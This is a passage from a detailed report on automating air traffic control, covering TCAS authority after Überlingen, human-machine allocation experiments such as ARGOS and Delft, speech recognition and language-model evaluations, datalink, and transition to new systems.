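| 23:34:56 | TCAS commands the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The 757's crew obeys. The Tupolev's crew is starting its descent and follows the controller, although the co-pilot points out the command to climb. |
| 23:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, then goes back to the late arrival. |
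| 23:35:19 | The 757's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in. |
| 23:35:32 | The aircraft collide just below 35,000 feet. All 71 people die. |

The controller acted too late to preserve separation, but the instruction to descend would probably still have prevented a collision if the 757 had stayed level. The TCAS commands would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller's screen did not show the TCAS commands, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction.

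The investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the airlines' manuals, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as more important than those from TCAS. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend while TCAS was commanding a climb.

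In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that TCAS commands override the controller's instructions, and pilots must never manoeuvre against a TCAS command. Pilots tell the controller about the command as soon as they can, and the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

Four years before the accident, the National Research Council panel had recommended that authority over flight paths be as unambiguous as possible and stay on the ground. ICAO's rule makes the authority unambiguous, but for some seconds gives it to a computer in the aircraft. Whether to follow the controller or the machine mattered less than having everyone follow the same one. Any scheme for sharing a sector needs to make it just as clear who is in charge of each aircraft at each moment. Some of the losses of separation in NASA's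 2010 simulation happened partly because that was unclear.

### By task or by flight

The two main ways to divide a sector's work are by task and by flight. When work is divided by task, the machine does part of the work on every flight, typically by proposing a clearance that the controller approves or rejects. When it is divided by flight, the machine takes complete control of some simple flights, and the controller handles the others from start to finish. Carmakers face a similar choice between driver assistance that works on many roads and driverless taxis that operate only in certain cities.

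De Rooij's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), argues against dividing the work by task alone. Under that arrangement, the machine proposes each clearance and the controller reviews it. To judge a proposal properly, the controller must examine the same traffic and work out whether the plan is safe, which can take as long as devising one. De Rooij compares the machine to a trainee who needs constant supervision. Controllers also tend to reject solutions that differ from the ones they would have chosen. If they approve proposals without checking them, they save time but no longer provide a safeguard.

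Dividing by flight avoids much of this duplication. Controllers practise the whole job every day, from spotting a conflict to solving it, but on fewer aircraft. However, a flight under the machine's control may be on course to pass too close to one under the controller's, which researchers call a mixed conflict. Someone has to decide which aircraft gives way, and the controller may hardly have looked at the machine's aircraft.

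Some researchers have proposed dividing flights among human controllers in a similar way, so that one person would follow an aircraft across a large area instead of handing it over at each sector boundary. The idea is more than twenty years old, but according to de Rooij no provider uses it.

### ARGOS

The Maastricht centre controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany. Its ARGOS project combines both ways of dividing the work. In the plans that de Rooij describes, ARGOS could operate at three levels, which differ from the other scales in use:

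- At level 1, ARGOS suggests a plan for every flight. If the controller approves it, ARGOS sends the clearances to aircraft that have datalink.
- At level 2, an algorithm assigns some flights to ARGOS, which controls them itself. The controller handles the rest and can take any flight back.
- At level 3, ARGOS controls every flight and alerts the controller when one goes beyond what it can handle.

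Level 1 divides the work by task and level 2 by flight. Level 3 is close to the arrangement Bainbridge warned about, since the controller mostly watches and steps in for the hard cases. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives night traffic as an example of when the system might carry out its own solutions. Light traffic leaves more time to recover from a failure, but a controller with almost nothing to do at three in the morning is also less likely to be alert.

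Maastricht has begun with tools that only give controllers information. Since 2020, the menus controllers use to choose a height have used colour to mark the levels that other aircraft occupy. In 2024, the centre added a display of the headings and heights that will be free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. In early 2025, De Rooij described the automatic control of flights as still in development, and he did not expect a program to get full authority over them soon.

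Better data from newer aircraft should help. These aircraft can send the ground the path their own computers predict, including where they plan to start descending, which is otherwise hard to predict. About 130 of the centre's 5,500 daily flights did this in 2024, and the centre expected 800 a day in 2026.

The stated aim of the ARGOS project is to leave routine work to the machine so that controllers can concentrate on difficult traffic. The centre could then use the time saved to run larger or busier sectors with the same staff. That would make ARGOS economically worthwhile, but each controller would have more aircraft to look after if the system failed.

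### The Delft experiments

De Rooij, Tisza and Borst first tested dividing the work by flight with six Maastricht controllers. Each controller handled the same simulated traffic for 90 minutes, with 15 to 30 aircraft in the airspace at a time, and could hand any flight to a simple rule-based program or take it back. The program could change an aircraft's height but could not turn it or shorten its route. The controller had to resolve any conflict between a flight the program was handling and one the controller was handling.

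The display suggested a different split for each controller. One split had the program take every flight that needed to climb or descend by no more than 2,000 feet. Most of the controllers ignored the suggestions. Every controller gave the program at least half of the flights, and overall they controlled flights themselves for 23% of the flying time. Yet they issued 51% of the clearances, partly because they often took an aircraft back to give it a shortcut and then returned it to the program, sometimes within a minute.

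The controllers' trust in the program was very low after ten minutes of training but largely recovered during the run. Their workload ratings had no clear link to the share of flights the program handled. After delegating nearly everything for an hour, one controller started taking flights back as a "test", which de Rooij and colleagues think may have been a sign of boredom.

All six controllers reported paying less attention to the program's flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. A conflict alert surprised one controller because the automated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft" (blue was the colour of the program's flights). This is the out-of-the-loop problem again, but limited to part of the traffic.

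That made the choice of flights important. De Rooij asked 15 controllers to judge how complex individual flights were in snapshots of real traffic. They largely agreed about the easiest and hardest flights, so one set of rules for choosing flights could probably work for all controllers. A flight's complexity depended mostly on how close it would come to others. A jet in level flight near other traffic could be more work than one climbing through empty sky.

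In the thesis's final experiment, 14 controllers handled the same 25 minutes of traffic over Belgium and its surroundings twice, under different rules for dividing the flights. Each rule was meant to give the program about half:

- The flow rule gave it flights that needed to climb or descend by less than 5,000 feet, plus all arrivals at and departures from Amsterdam.
- The interaction rule ran the traffic forward in a quick simulation that ignored conflicts. If two flights would come within about 10 miles of each other at similar heights, it gave both to the program or both to the controller.

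The program could now shorten routes as well, but it still left mixed conflicts to the controllers, who could not take its flights back.

Under the flow rule, eight of the 14 controllers got an alert that two aircraft were within two minutes of losing separation, while none did under the interaction rule. Most of the alerts came from one spot, where the program brought Amsterdam arrivals down later than controllers do. Neighbouring centres have written agreements about the height at which aircraft should cross a boundary, and the program did not fully account for them. Nine controllers preferred the interaction rule, two preferred the flow rule and three were indifferent. The interaction rule also reduced the number of mixed pairs that controllers felt they had to check, but total distance flown was almost the same under both rules.

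The simulations are good evidence that the choice of flights matters, but weaker evidence that the arrangement is safe. They had no wind or emergencies, and the program never failed. Controllers sent their clearances by datalink, so they did not have to talk to pilots. Six of the 14 controllers said they trusted the program only a little or not at all.

At its busiest, the final experiment had 35 aircraft in airspace where, according to de Rooij, controllers may handle 24 at peak moments. If the program had stopped then, one controller would have been responsible for all 35, having barely looked at about half of them. Dividing the work by flight keeps controllers in practice, but it does not give them the capacity to take over everything. A centre would need spare controllers nearby, or would have to limit traffic to what one person could take on at short notice, which would cancel much of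 the gain.

### One controller instead of two

Another way to save labour is to replace the second person in a sector team with software. The remaining controller then has more to do and so is less likely to become bored, but has no colleague to notice mistakes.

Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, tested this at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Seven controllers from Germany and Austria ran a simulated high-altitude sector over north-west Germany, in the usual two-person team and alone. When alone, they had six extra tools, including one that highlighted conflicts expected within five minutes and one that automatically accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they caused no conflict. The researchers also assumed that every aircraft could receive basic instructions by datalink.

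Traffic was at either 40% or 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the maximum the provider allows. Hunger and colleagues chose 80% because they thought it would feel like a full load to controllers who did not know the sector or the equipment.

| | Two controllers, 40% | One controller, 40% | Two controllers, 80% | One controller, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Losses of separation | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
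| Aircraft leaving at the wrong height, average per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Share of time the controller spent talking on the radio | 14% | 2% | 22% | 2% |

Hunger and colleagues found no sign that working alone was less safe at up to 80% of capacity. There was no loss of separation in the 14 solo runs, which is encouraging, although the researchers say the difference was not statistically significant. They also told the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers not to correct mistakes, which made errors more frequent than in real operations.

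The single controllers had extra tools and datalink that the pairs lacked, so the comparison does not show that one controller is as good as two with the same equipment. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to datalink because radio use fell so sharply. A pair with datalink might have done even better.

If one controller could handle 80% of the traffic that two can, the gain would be large, at 60% more traffic per controller. But part of that gain would be possible without new tools. An earlier study that Hunger and colleagues cite assumed that a second controller adds 60% to a sector's capacity, which implies that one controller alone can already handle 62.5% of what two can. On that assumption, the tools and datalink raise the figure from 62.5% to 80%.

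The researchers included some small disturbances, such as a sick passenger, a failed datalink message and a pilot asking for a different altitude. They did not test storms, military activity, a failure of the support tools or several neighbouring sectors with one controller each. A second person is most useful in those conditions. At Überlingen, a controller was working alone while several pieces of equipment were out of service, with nobody to watch the other screen.

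### What controllers report

Simulator experiments with six or 14 people cannot show how automation has changed everyday work, so researchers also ask controllers about it. *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* (Hendrikse, 2025), a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Cape Town, combines a survey of controllers with a review of earlier research and an analysis of aviation law. The survey was qualitative, so it can describe problems controllers face but not how common they are.

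The controllers said that their workload rises significantly when automation fails. They also said that they follow procedures even when the procedures are inaccurate. This is worrying because a controller who follows a wrong procedure is not adding the judgement that is supposed to justify keeping a person in the loop. None of the controllers could say how AI is currently used in air traffic management, and most did not trust it or believe that it could control traffic without them.

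The evidence on over-reliance is less clear. Hendrikse's abstract attributes complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills to the earlier research she reviewed. But in the University of Cape Town's *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025), she says the controllers she surveyed reported becoming too trusting of automation and losing manual skills. If they did, their reports deserve some weight because admitting this goes against their own interest.

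Self-reports can miss complacency and lost awareness of the traffic, because people often don't notice these problems in themselves. In the first Delft experiment, the controllers' estimates of how much flying time they had delegated were mostly close to the true figure. But all six rated their situational awareness as at least acceptable, including the one whom a conflict alert had taken by surprise. People seem to report their own actions more reliably than their lapses in awareness.

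Controllers' reports of their workload can also disagree with measurements. In the DLR study, controllers answered the regular on-screen workload question faster when working alone than in a two-person team, which suggests that they had more time to spare. Yet in questionnaires they rated their workload higher when alone. Either result could be misleading. Controllers in teams may have answered late because they were talking to each other, and those working alone may have been reporting the strain of new equipment. Opinions about automation also mix observation with worry about jobs, and controllers who distrust AI in general may judge a particular tool more harshly than it deserves.

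### Is partial automation worse than either extreme?

The 1998 panel assumed that controllers must be able to step in when software fails, and even take over completely. It therefore argued for human-centred automation, in which designers automate tasks to make up for human weaknesses and leave people the tasks that use their strengths. It said designers should involve controllers in the design, test tools with people in realistic simulations and introduce the tools gradually. For the same reason, it recommended that automation of risky decisions go no further than suggesting a preferred action. If designers did go further, the panel wanted controllers to be able to adjust the degree of automation to their workload. It also recommended that recovery from a failure never depend on skills that are likely to fade.

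The opposing view is that partial automation is the most dangerous arrangement, because it makes people responsible for a process they no longer perform. Young and Stanton (2023), whose work de Rooij discusses, propose a "cliff-edge" principle: people should stay in charge of a task until a machine can do it without them, and the switch should then happen in one step. People who do the whole job stay alert and skilled, and a machine that needs no help has no operator who might be confused by it.

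Research on failures supports part of this. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was greatest once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The panel drew its line at almost exactly that point, so the finding supports the panel's limit at least as well as it supports the cliff edge.

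There is also evidence that partial automation isn't always worse than the extremes. De Rooij cites an air traffic control study by Martin and colleagues (2016) in which full automation performed worse overall than an intermediate level that involved both person and machine. Today's system is partly automated and has an excellent safety record. The danger seems to come specifically from arrangements in which the machine decides and the person is supposed to catch its errors.

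The cliff-edge principle also has practical problems. No machine can yet handle a busy sector without human help, so the choice today is between different amounts of human control. Developers would also struggle to show that a machine was ready without first letting it control traffic under supervision, which is the arrangement the principle tries to avoid.

De Rooij proposes applying the principle to a few simple flights at a time and giving the controller better information about the rest, without suggesting solutions. Under Maastricht's own plans, by contrast, ARGOS would also suggest plans for the flights it does not control. De Rooij's approach is a reasonable way to get the benefits of both views, though the Delft experiments show that controllers would still have to deal with mixed conflicts and take over if the machine failed.

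He also suggests reversing the usual order, so that the controller devises a clearance first and the machine then checks it, suggesting an alternative only if it is clearly better. The controller would keep practising the skills needed in an emergency, and the machine would do the constant checking that people do badly. But controllers would still do all the work they do now, so this would do little for a provider that wants automation because it is short of staff.

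## Automating procedures designed for people

Controllers give clearances to crews by talking, and many of their procedures exist because people mishear, forget and can follow only so many aircraft. A program that issues clearances has different weaknesses. Its developers can teach it to talk like a controller, or they can change the procedures so that it doesn't need to.

### How the procedures reflect human limits

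All the aircraft in a sector normally share one radio channel with the controller, and if two people transmit at once, they block each other, as happened near Washington. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) reports that in ten hours of recordings from the FAA's Kansas City centre, someone was talking 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. Heavy traffic, storms and turbulence made the channel busier, so pilots had the most trouble getting through when they were most likely to need a new route or height.

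Terminal airspace is busier. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that in the approach sectors of five TRACONs, a new aircraft called in every 86 seconds on average. Each aircraft took about 13 messages and 76 seconds of airtime, so the frequency was seldom silent. A computer would still have to talk to aircraft one at a time, even if it could plan for 200 at once.

Providers size sectors to what one controller or a small team can handle. When traffic grows, they can split a sector in two, giving each half its own team and channel. But every aircraft that crosses the new boundary then needs another handoff. The first controller reads out the new frequency, the pilot repeats it and checks in with the next controller, and that controller replies. In the Kansas City recordings, frequency changes and replies to check-ins made up 61% of what the controllers transmitted. Handoffs, including the waits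 for an answer, occupied the channel for about two of the ten hours. A program that could follow any number of aircraft would not need most of these boundaries, but if it took over today's sectors one by one, all the handoffs would remain.

The wording of clearances allows for noise, accents and limited memory. Controllers and pilots use set phrases, say most numbers digit by digit and pronounce nine as "niner" so that nobody hears it as five. Readbacks let controllers catch many of the remaining mistakes. In the Kansas City recordings, pilots read back 9 of 1,169 clearances and instructions incorrectly (0.77%), and controllers corrected 7 of the 9.

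Other procedures depend on eyesight or local knowledge. Visual separation lets a tower run aircraft closer together than radar rules allow. An automated tower could rely on a pilot's report of having another aircraft in sight, as the controller near Washington did, or it could apply the radar rules and handle fewer aircraft. Controllers also know their centre's agreements with its neighbours, which caused problems for the program in the Delft experiments. They learn smaller local habits on the job. Developers could write most of this knowledge into software, but someone would first have to collect it for every sector.

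### One clearance in six steps

Suppose a Denver flight radios an automated controller to request a climb from 30,000 to 36,000 feet while another jet is crossing at 33,000. The system should clear the flight by radio to climb to 32,000 feet, which a controller would call "flight level three two zero". This takes six steps, and the pilot's readback exposes mistakes in only some of them.

| Step | A possible mistake | Would the readback expose it? |
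|---|---|---|
| Hear the call | Another pilot's transmission covers the callsign | No, because there is no clearance to read back yet |
| Transcribe it | "Three six zero" becomes "three one zero" | No, the pilot correctly repeats a clearance to the wrong height |
| Interpret it | The machine credits the request to a flight with a similar callsign | Perhaps, if the other crew questions a climb it never asked for |
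| Decide | The machine overlooks the crossing jet and approves 36,000 feet | No |
| Speak | Static hides a digit, and the pilot hears "three four zero" | Yes |
| Check the readback | The pilot says "three four zero" and the machine hears "three two zero" | No, the check itself has failed |

If each step works 99% of the time, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all six work is $0.99^6$, or about 94%. The Kansas City controllers issued about 117 clearances and instructions an hour, so a machine in their place would make about seven mistakes an hour. Even at 99.9% per step, it would make about two every three hours.

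Neither assumption quite holds. People and procedures correct some errors, though the readback mostly catches mistakes in how the clearance reached the pilot. Failures also tend to occur together, because a noisy call is hard to hear, transcribe and interpret, so the total number of bad clearances is smaller than the multiplication suggests. But a weak radio or unfamiliar accent will probably make the readback hard to understand too, so the readback is least reliable when the clearance is most likely to be wrong.

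### How well machines hear the radio

Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) adapted a small language model that takes sound as input. Its word error rate was 1.2% on clean recordings of simulated control and 16.7% on real radio traffic in Czech-accented English. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator, cites almost the same two figures for a different model from 2024, tested on other real recordings. Speech recognition is close to good enough in a quiet simulator, but an error rate of one word in six is far too high for real radio traffic.

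Accents and vocabulary also vary from place to place. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (Park and Yang, 2026) tested Whisper Large-v3, a widely used speech recogniser, on tower recordings from Daytona Beach in Florida. It got 67% of words wrong at first and 26% after training on 673 local transmissions. Adding 288 artificial recordings lowered the rate to 22%, but the average gain over five repeats of the comparison was less than one percentage point. A recogniser therefore also needs local training, and somebody who knows the airport has to transcribe the recordings.

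Word error rate also gives every word equal weight, so a program can improve its score without getting safer. Missing a "good day" does no harm, but getting one digit of a callsign wrong may send a clearance to the wrong aircraft. When Park and Yang added the artificial speech, the number of transmissions with a fully correct callsign fell from 79 to 76 out of 133.

Radar can help an automated controller recognize spoken callsigns by showing which aircraft are in its sector. The program can then pick the best match from perhaps 20 candidates instead of from every callsign in the world. *ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that improved recognition by giving the program this kind of traffic data. Heights and headings are harder to recognize, because many values are plausible for any given aircraft.

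### Checking the readback

Early automated systems were poor at checking readbacks, even though this should be the easiest listening task because the system already has the instruction the pilot should repeat. Chung cites a comparison by Pilmannová in which people judged 95.6% of readbacks correctly, compared with 59.9% for an automated system. Newer systems do much better, at least on text. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% accuracy in classifying readbacks in partly artificial dialogues.

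Suppose a checker caught 95% of wrong readbacks and wrongly flagged 5% of correct ones. At Kansas City's rates, pilots would make about nine errors in ten hours, and the checker would miss one roughly every 22 hours. The controllers missed two in ten hours, so the checker might well do better than people, although two misses is a very small sample. The checker would also raise about six false alarms an hour, for about one real error. A busy controller would probably start ignoring them. An automated controller could ask the pilot to repeat the message after each alarm, which would take about a minute of airtime an hour.

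This estimate assumes that the checker receives the right words. With a 17% word error rate, it would often compare the clearance with something the pilot never said.

### Language models as controllers

General-purpose language models are natural candidates for interpreting requests and phrasing replies. Project Bluebird's exam offers no guidance here, because its agents bypass voice.

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested nine models on the radio calls of a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. Each model received the pilot's 36 calls in order, as text, and had to answer as the controller. They tried five sets of instructions, ranging from a short description of the role to a long list of strict rules. They also varied whether the model saw a transcript of another flight as an example, and whether the conversation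 history contained its own replies or the real controllers' replies. With three runs of every combination, they collected 19,440 replies.

They compared the replies with the real controllers' words using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards using the same words in the same order. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the example and the real history, scored 0.31. The lighter instructions worked best. Under the strictest ones, models tended to answer only "Roger", and each bare "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. In one run, a model missed a handoff this way. Replacing the model's replies with the real history raised the average score under those instructions from 0.16 to 0.22, but the history made no significant difference across all five sets of instructions. With the real history, the models also copied the controllers' habit of reading out winds and pressure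 settings, but they invented the numbers.

How closely a reply matches one controller's wording is a poor measure of its safety. A climb to 32,000 feet and a turn behind the crossing jet are both safe instructions for the Denver flight, but they share hardly any words. A reply that differs from the controller's by one digit would score very high on similarity and could cause a collision.

The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5.5, rate 4,500 of the closest-matching replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. A human expert who rated 180 of them scored them about a point higher and also put correctness last. The expert could see GPT-5.5's scores, which probably brought the two sets of ratings closer together. Still, models that sound right when they are wrong are especially dangerous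 on the radio, because a pilot is less likely to question a fluent, confident clearance.

The low correctness scores partly reflect the design of the test, which gave the models no radar picture, current weather or flight plans. A human controller could not have given the right instruction without them either. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that better instructions to the models will not close the gap and that models need live data. Using a transcript did make the test easier in one respect, because the pilot's calls were fixed and a wrong answer never led to a confused or alarmed reply.

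#### Which words the models get wrong

Two tests from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore measured only understanding and gave more weight to mistakes that could hurt someone. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 ground-control transmissions from Changi Airport, about 1.2 hours of speech. Models had to extract the type of action and its details, such as the callsign, the taxiway and where to stop. Five tower controllers in Beijing rated how much each detail mattered, so a missed runway counted 19 times as much as a missed greeting.

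A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had the best weighted score, 0.69 out of 1. On a strict measure, which gives no credit unless the action and every critical detail are right, GPT-5.1 led with 42%. The models were good at extracting callsigns and radio frequencies, but much worse at extracting runway names and the conditions that limit a movement, such as an instruction to stop short of a runway. Some models extracted fewer than one in five runway names, though the sample contained only 68.

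The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini the output of speech recognisers instead of the clean transcripts. Its weighted score fell from 0.45 to between 0.04 and 0.07 with the Whisper recognisers, and its strict score fell from 16% to zero. The drop illustrates how errors multiply, but GPT-4o-mini was one of the weaker models in the test, and the recognisers were general-purpose. A stronger model with a recogniser trained on Changi's own recordings should lose less.

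A larger follow-up, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), based the weights partly on ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. It tested eight models on 500 transcribed instructions from American and European traffic. GPT-5.4 got every action and detail right in 44% of them. Adding rules and worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 41% to 61%. Extra training that penalised dangerous mistakes more heavily raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, from 3% to 60%.

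The models again did poorly on conditions. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but an aircraft that climbs before reaching the waypoint RIVER may come too close to another. The strict scores make the danger look somewhat greater than it is, since a model could lose credit for putting a correct heading under the wrong label.

All these tests are small, and none covers a model working with live traffic data and a trained recogniser, as an automated controller would. Stronger models have appeared since, and the gains from extra training suggest that many of the mistakes can be fixed. But a model that improved from 44% to 99% on the strict measure would still misunderstand about one instruction in a hundred.

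### Sending text instead

Datalink, which the industry calls controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), sends messages as text, so they don't have to be spoken, heard or transcribed. Each message goes to one aircraft, so another crew can't accept it by mistake, and the pilot answers with a button. According to *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, from the American pilots' union ALPA, crews don't have to read the clearance back by voice unless a controller asks. The message stays on the screen, so nobody has to remember it, and crews can often load a new route straight into the flight computer.

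Eight of the nine readback errors in the Kansas City recordings involved radio frequencies, which datalink can send as text. Lennertz and colleagues calculated that frequency changes and altitude clearances made up 46% of controllers' transmissions. Even with datalink, a pilot who changes sector still has to check in by voice in most cases. The FAA plans a message that tells crews to listen on a new frequency without checking in, but only where the controller stays the same, according to the *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), which L3Harris, the agency's datalink contractor, sends to airlines.

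#### New delays and new mistakes

Datalink's main drawback is that it is slower than voice. In the Kansas City recordings, pilots began answering a frequency change by voice an average of eight seconds after the controller's call began. In an early datalink trial at Maastricht, about two decades ago, an exchange took 49 seconds on average, FlightGlobal reported. Equipment has improved since, but Wüstenbecker, Jameel and Schier-Morgenthal note in *Analysis and Prediction of Pilot Response Time to Air Traffic Control Clearances* that few studies have used large amounts of operational data to show how quickly pilots respond to clearances.

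At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 6.5 nautical miles in 49 seconds, which is more than the separation minimum. Those 49 seconds matter little if the conflict is eight minutes away, when Erzberger's algorithm would normally act, but a great deal in the last minute or two. On final approach, an aircraft flying at 180 knots covers about 2.5 miles in that time, which can be the entire gap to the aircraft ahead. Pilots close to the ground also have less time to read a screen. L3Harris tells crews to use voice for requests to fly around weather if time is short.

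Datalink also has its own kinds of mistake. L3Harris and EUROCONTROL's *Recommended Practices for CPDLC in Europe* (2026) warn crews about several of them:

- If a controller hasn't answered a pilot's request after seven and a half minutes, some Airbus cockpits alternate the words "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY". Some crews have taken this as approval and changed course.
- Some flight computers load the wrong waypoint when two share a name, a relative of the fault that stopped the UK's flight planning system in 2023.
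- A message that begins "CLEARED TO" and lists several waypoints after "VIA" changes the whole route. Crews can mistake it for permission to fly straight to the first point named.
- Some arrival routes don't load when the pilot presses the load button, so the crew has to enter them by hand.

These mistakes happen when a person reads the text or a flight computer processes it, so an automated controller would be as exposed to them as a human one. Missing replies, a more mundane problem, account for about a quarter of datalink issues in the United States, and after each one the controller has to go back to the radio.

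Pilots also lose the chance to overhear each other. On a shared channel, a crew can learn that the aircraft ahead has hit turbulence, or notice that a controller has cleared someone else onto its runway. According to Park and Yang, the NTSB found that separate radio frequencies had increased the risk before the Washington collision. A sector that ran entirely on private text messages would similarly keep crews from following each other's exchanges with controllers, unless its designers found another way to share the information.

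#### How widely pilots use it

In October 2024, 41% of airline flights in American en-route airspace used datalink, according to FAA's *NAC Data Comm* (2024). If those flights were typical, and datalink replaced the 46% of controllers' transmissions that Lennertz and colleagues identified, it would have removed about a fifth of all controllers' transmissions. In Europe, more than 60% of aircraft were connected on peak days in 2025, according to SITA's *Summer 2025*, though SITA sells the network. Business aircraft are also adopting datalink. NBAA (2025), the American trade association for business aviation, reported that 3,689 general aviation aircraft had used en-route datalink over three months, slightly more than the 3,473 from the main airlines. Airliners account for most of the messages because they fly far more often.

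Datalink coverage is better at higher altitudes. AIN (2025) reports that the FAA does not guarantee en-route datalink below 16,000 feet. FLYING's *FAA’s Data Comm Tower Service Now Available at 62 U.S. Airports* describes a separate tower service at airports, which controllers use mainly for clearances before take-off, when a one-minute delay does no harm.

Datalink can also be unavailable in some airspace or unreliable on some aircraft. L3Harris reported that, as of June 2026, the FAA had temporarily switched off en-route datalink messages to aircraft at its New York and Washington centres. FAA's *En-Route CPDLC Participation List* (2026) names radio equipment, including some on the Airbus A350, that is prone to delivery faults until its owners update it. An automated controller that depended on datalink would need some other way to reach these aircraft.

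Newer aircraft already send their planned paths to Maastricht without anyone typing or reading them. CANSO's *EUROCONTROL MUAC and Indra launch the world’s most advanced controller-pilot communication system* (2022) calls this "silent" communication. These messages carry no clearances, so a pilot still has to accept every change of course.

### Imitate the controller or replace the voice?

The best argument for a machine that talks to pilots by radio is that it could work with every aircraft flying today. A 40-year-old Cessna and a new A350 both have a radio. An air navigation service provider could introduce the machine in one sector without waiting for airlines to buy anything. The cost of equipping fleets is one of the biggest obstacles to any other plan. Pilots would not have to learn new procedures, they could still overhear each other, and a human controller could take over on the same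 channel in the middle of a conversation. Developers can also build useful products from this work long before a machine is fit to control traffic. *ASTRA*'s simulator lets trainee controllers practise with a program that plays the pilots, where a misheard word endangers no one. A readback checker would help a human controller notice when a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly.

Supporters can also point out that an automated system doesn't need perfect speech recognition. It can prompt a pilot to repeat a message, as controllers do, and use radar to confirm that the aircraft is doing what it should. Speech recognition and language models are improving quickly, while the world's aircraft fleet changes slowly.

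The argument for replacing voice is that voice radio will remain a poor way to connect two computers, however much the technology improves. A machine that imitates a controller would turn an exact number into sound, and the pilot would have to turn the sound back into a number and type it into a flight computer. Each conversion can introduce an error, and the conversions exist only because people used to be at both ends. A digital message can include a code that shows whether any character has changed on the way, so the receiver can reject a damaged message. This is attractive because miscommunication is a serious problem. Deng and colleagues cite a NASA survey in which it played some part in about 80% of aviation incidents and accidents.

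Replacing voice with datalink would also remove the limit of one conversation at a time. A program could then handle larger sectors with fewer handoffs, or follow each flight across a whole country, which it could not do by imitating controllers on today's voice channels. The NASA and Delft experiments in automated separation already relied on datalink.

For routine cruise flights, replacing voice with datalink is the better choice, because there is time to wait for a reply and most messages are simple. For these flights, developers would do better to make datalink faster and more reliable than to make a program sound like a controller.

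Even with datalink, crews sometimes need to speak to a controller. L3Harris tells them to call by voice whenever a message confuses them, and a crew dealing with smoke or a failed engine may have no hands free to type. If datalink carried the routine messages, the remaining radio calls would be fewer but harder to understand, because they would be urgent, unusual, and often made by frightened people over bad connections. Speech recognisers have also had the least training on such calls. A fully automated system must by definition handle exceptions, so it would need to understand these calls even if it sent every ordinary clearance as text.

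## Replacing the system while it is in use

A system designed around machines would probably send clearances as text, have far fewer sector boundaries and let one program follow each flight across a country. But aircraft are in the air at every hour, so any replacement has to take over while controllers are still separating traffic with the old equipment.

### Running old and new together

A centre that changes its main computers normally keeps the old ones running beside the new. Controllers use the new system for a few hours at night, when traffic is light, and go back to the old one in the morning or as soon as something goes wrong. This can last for months, during which technicians maintain both systems and controllers have to fit in training during a staff shortage. The new system must also exchange handoffs with neighbouring centres that still have the old one, so its designers have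 to support the formats and procedures it is meant to replace.

Aircraft are harder to change than control centres because thousands of people own them. This leads to a period of mixed equipage, in which some aircraft have the new equipment and others do not.

Suppose 70% of aircraft have the equipment a new system needs, and that each aircraft's chance of having it is independent of the others. The chance that two aircraft on crossing paths both have it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A procedure that needs both to have it, such as letting two aircraft fly closer together because each reports its exact path, would apply to fewer than half of all pairs. If a program needed all 20 aircraft in a sector to have the equipment, the chance of that would be $0.7^{20}$, about 1 in 1,250. Even if 95% of aircraft were equipped, all 20 would be equipped only 36% of the time.

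Designers can reduce this problem. If a program can solve a conflict by moving just one of the two aircraft, only that aircraft needs to be equipped. In the 70% example, 91% of pairs include at least one equipped aircraft. However, someone still has to talk to the other aircraft, which brings back the mixed conflicts that troubled controllers in the Delft experiments.

A provider can also keep aircraft that have the new equipment apart from those that don't. Over most of the North Atlantic, an aircraft needs datalink to cruise between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. The rule works well there because nearly all the traffic is long-haul airliners. The same rule over Ohio would force the excluded aircraft to fly lower or later, and their owners would object to Congress.

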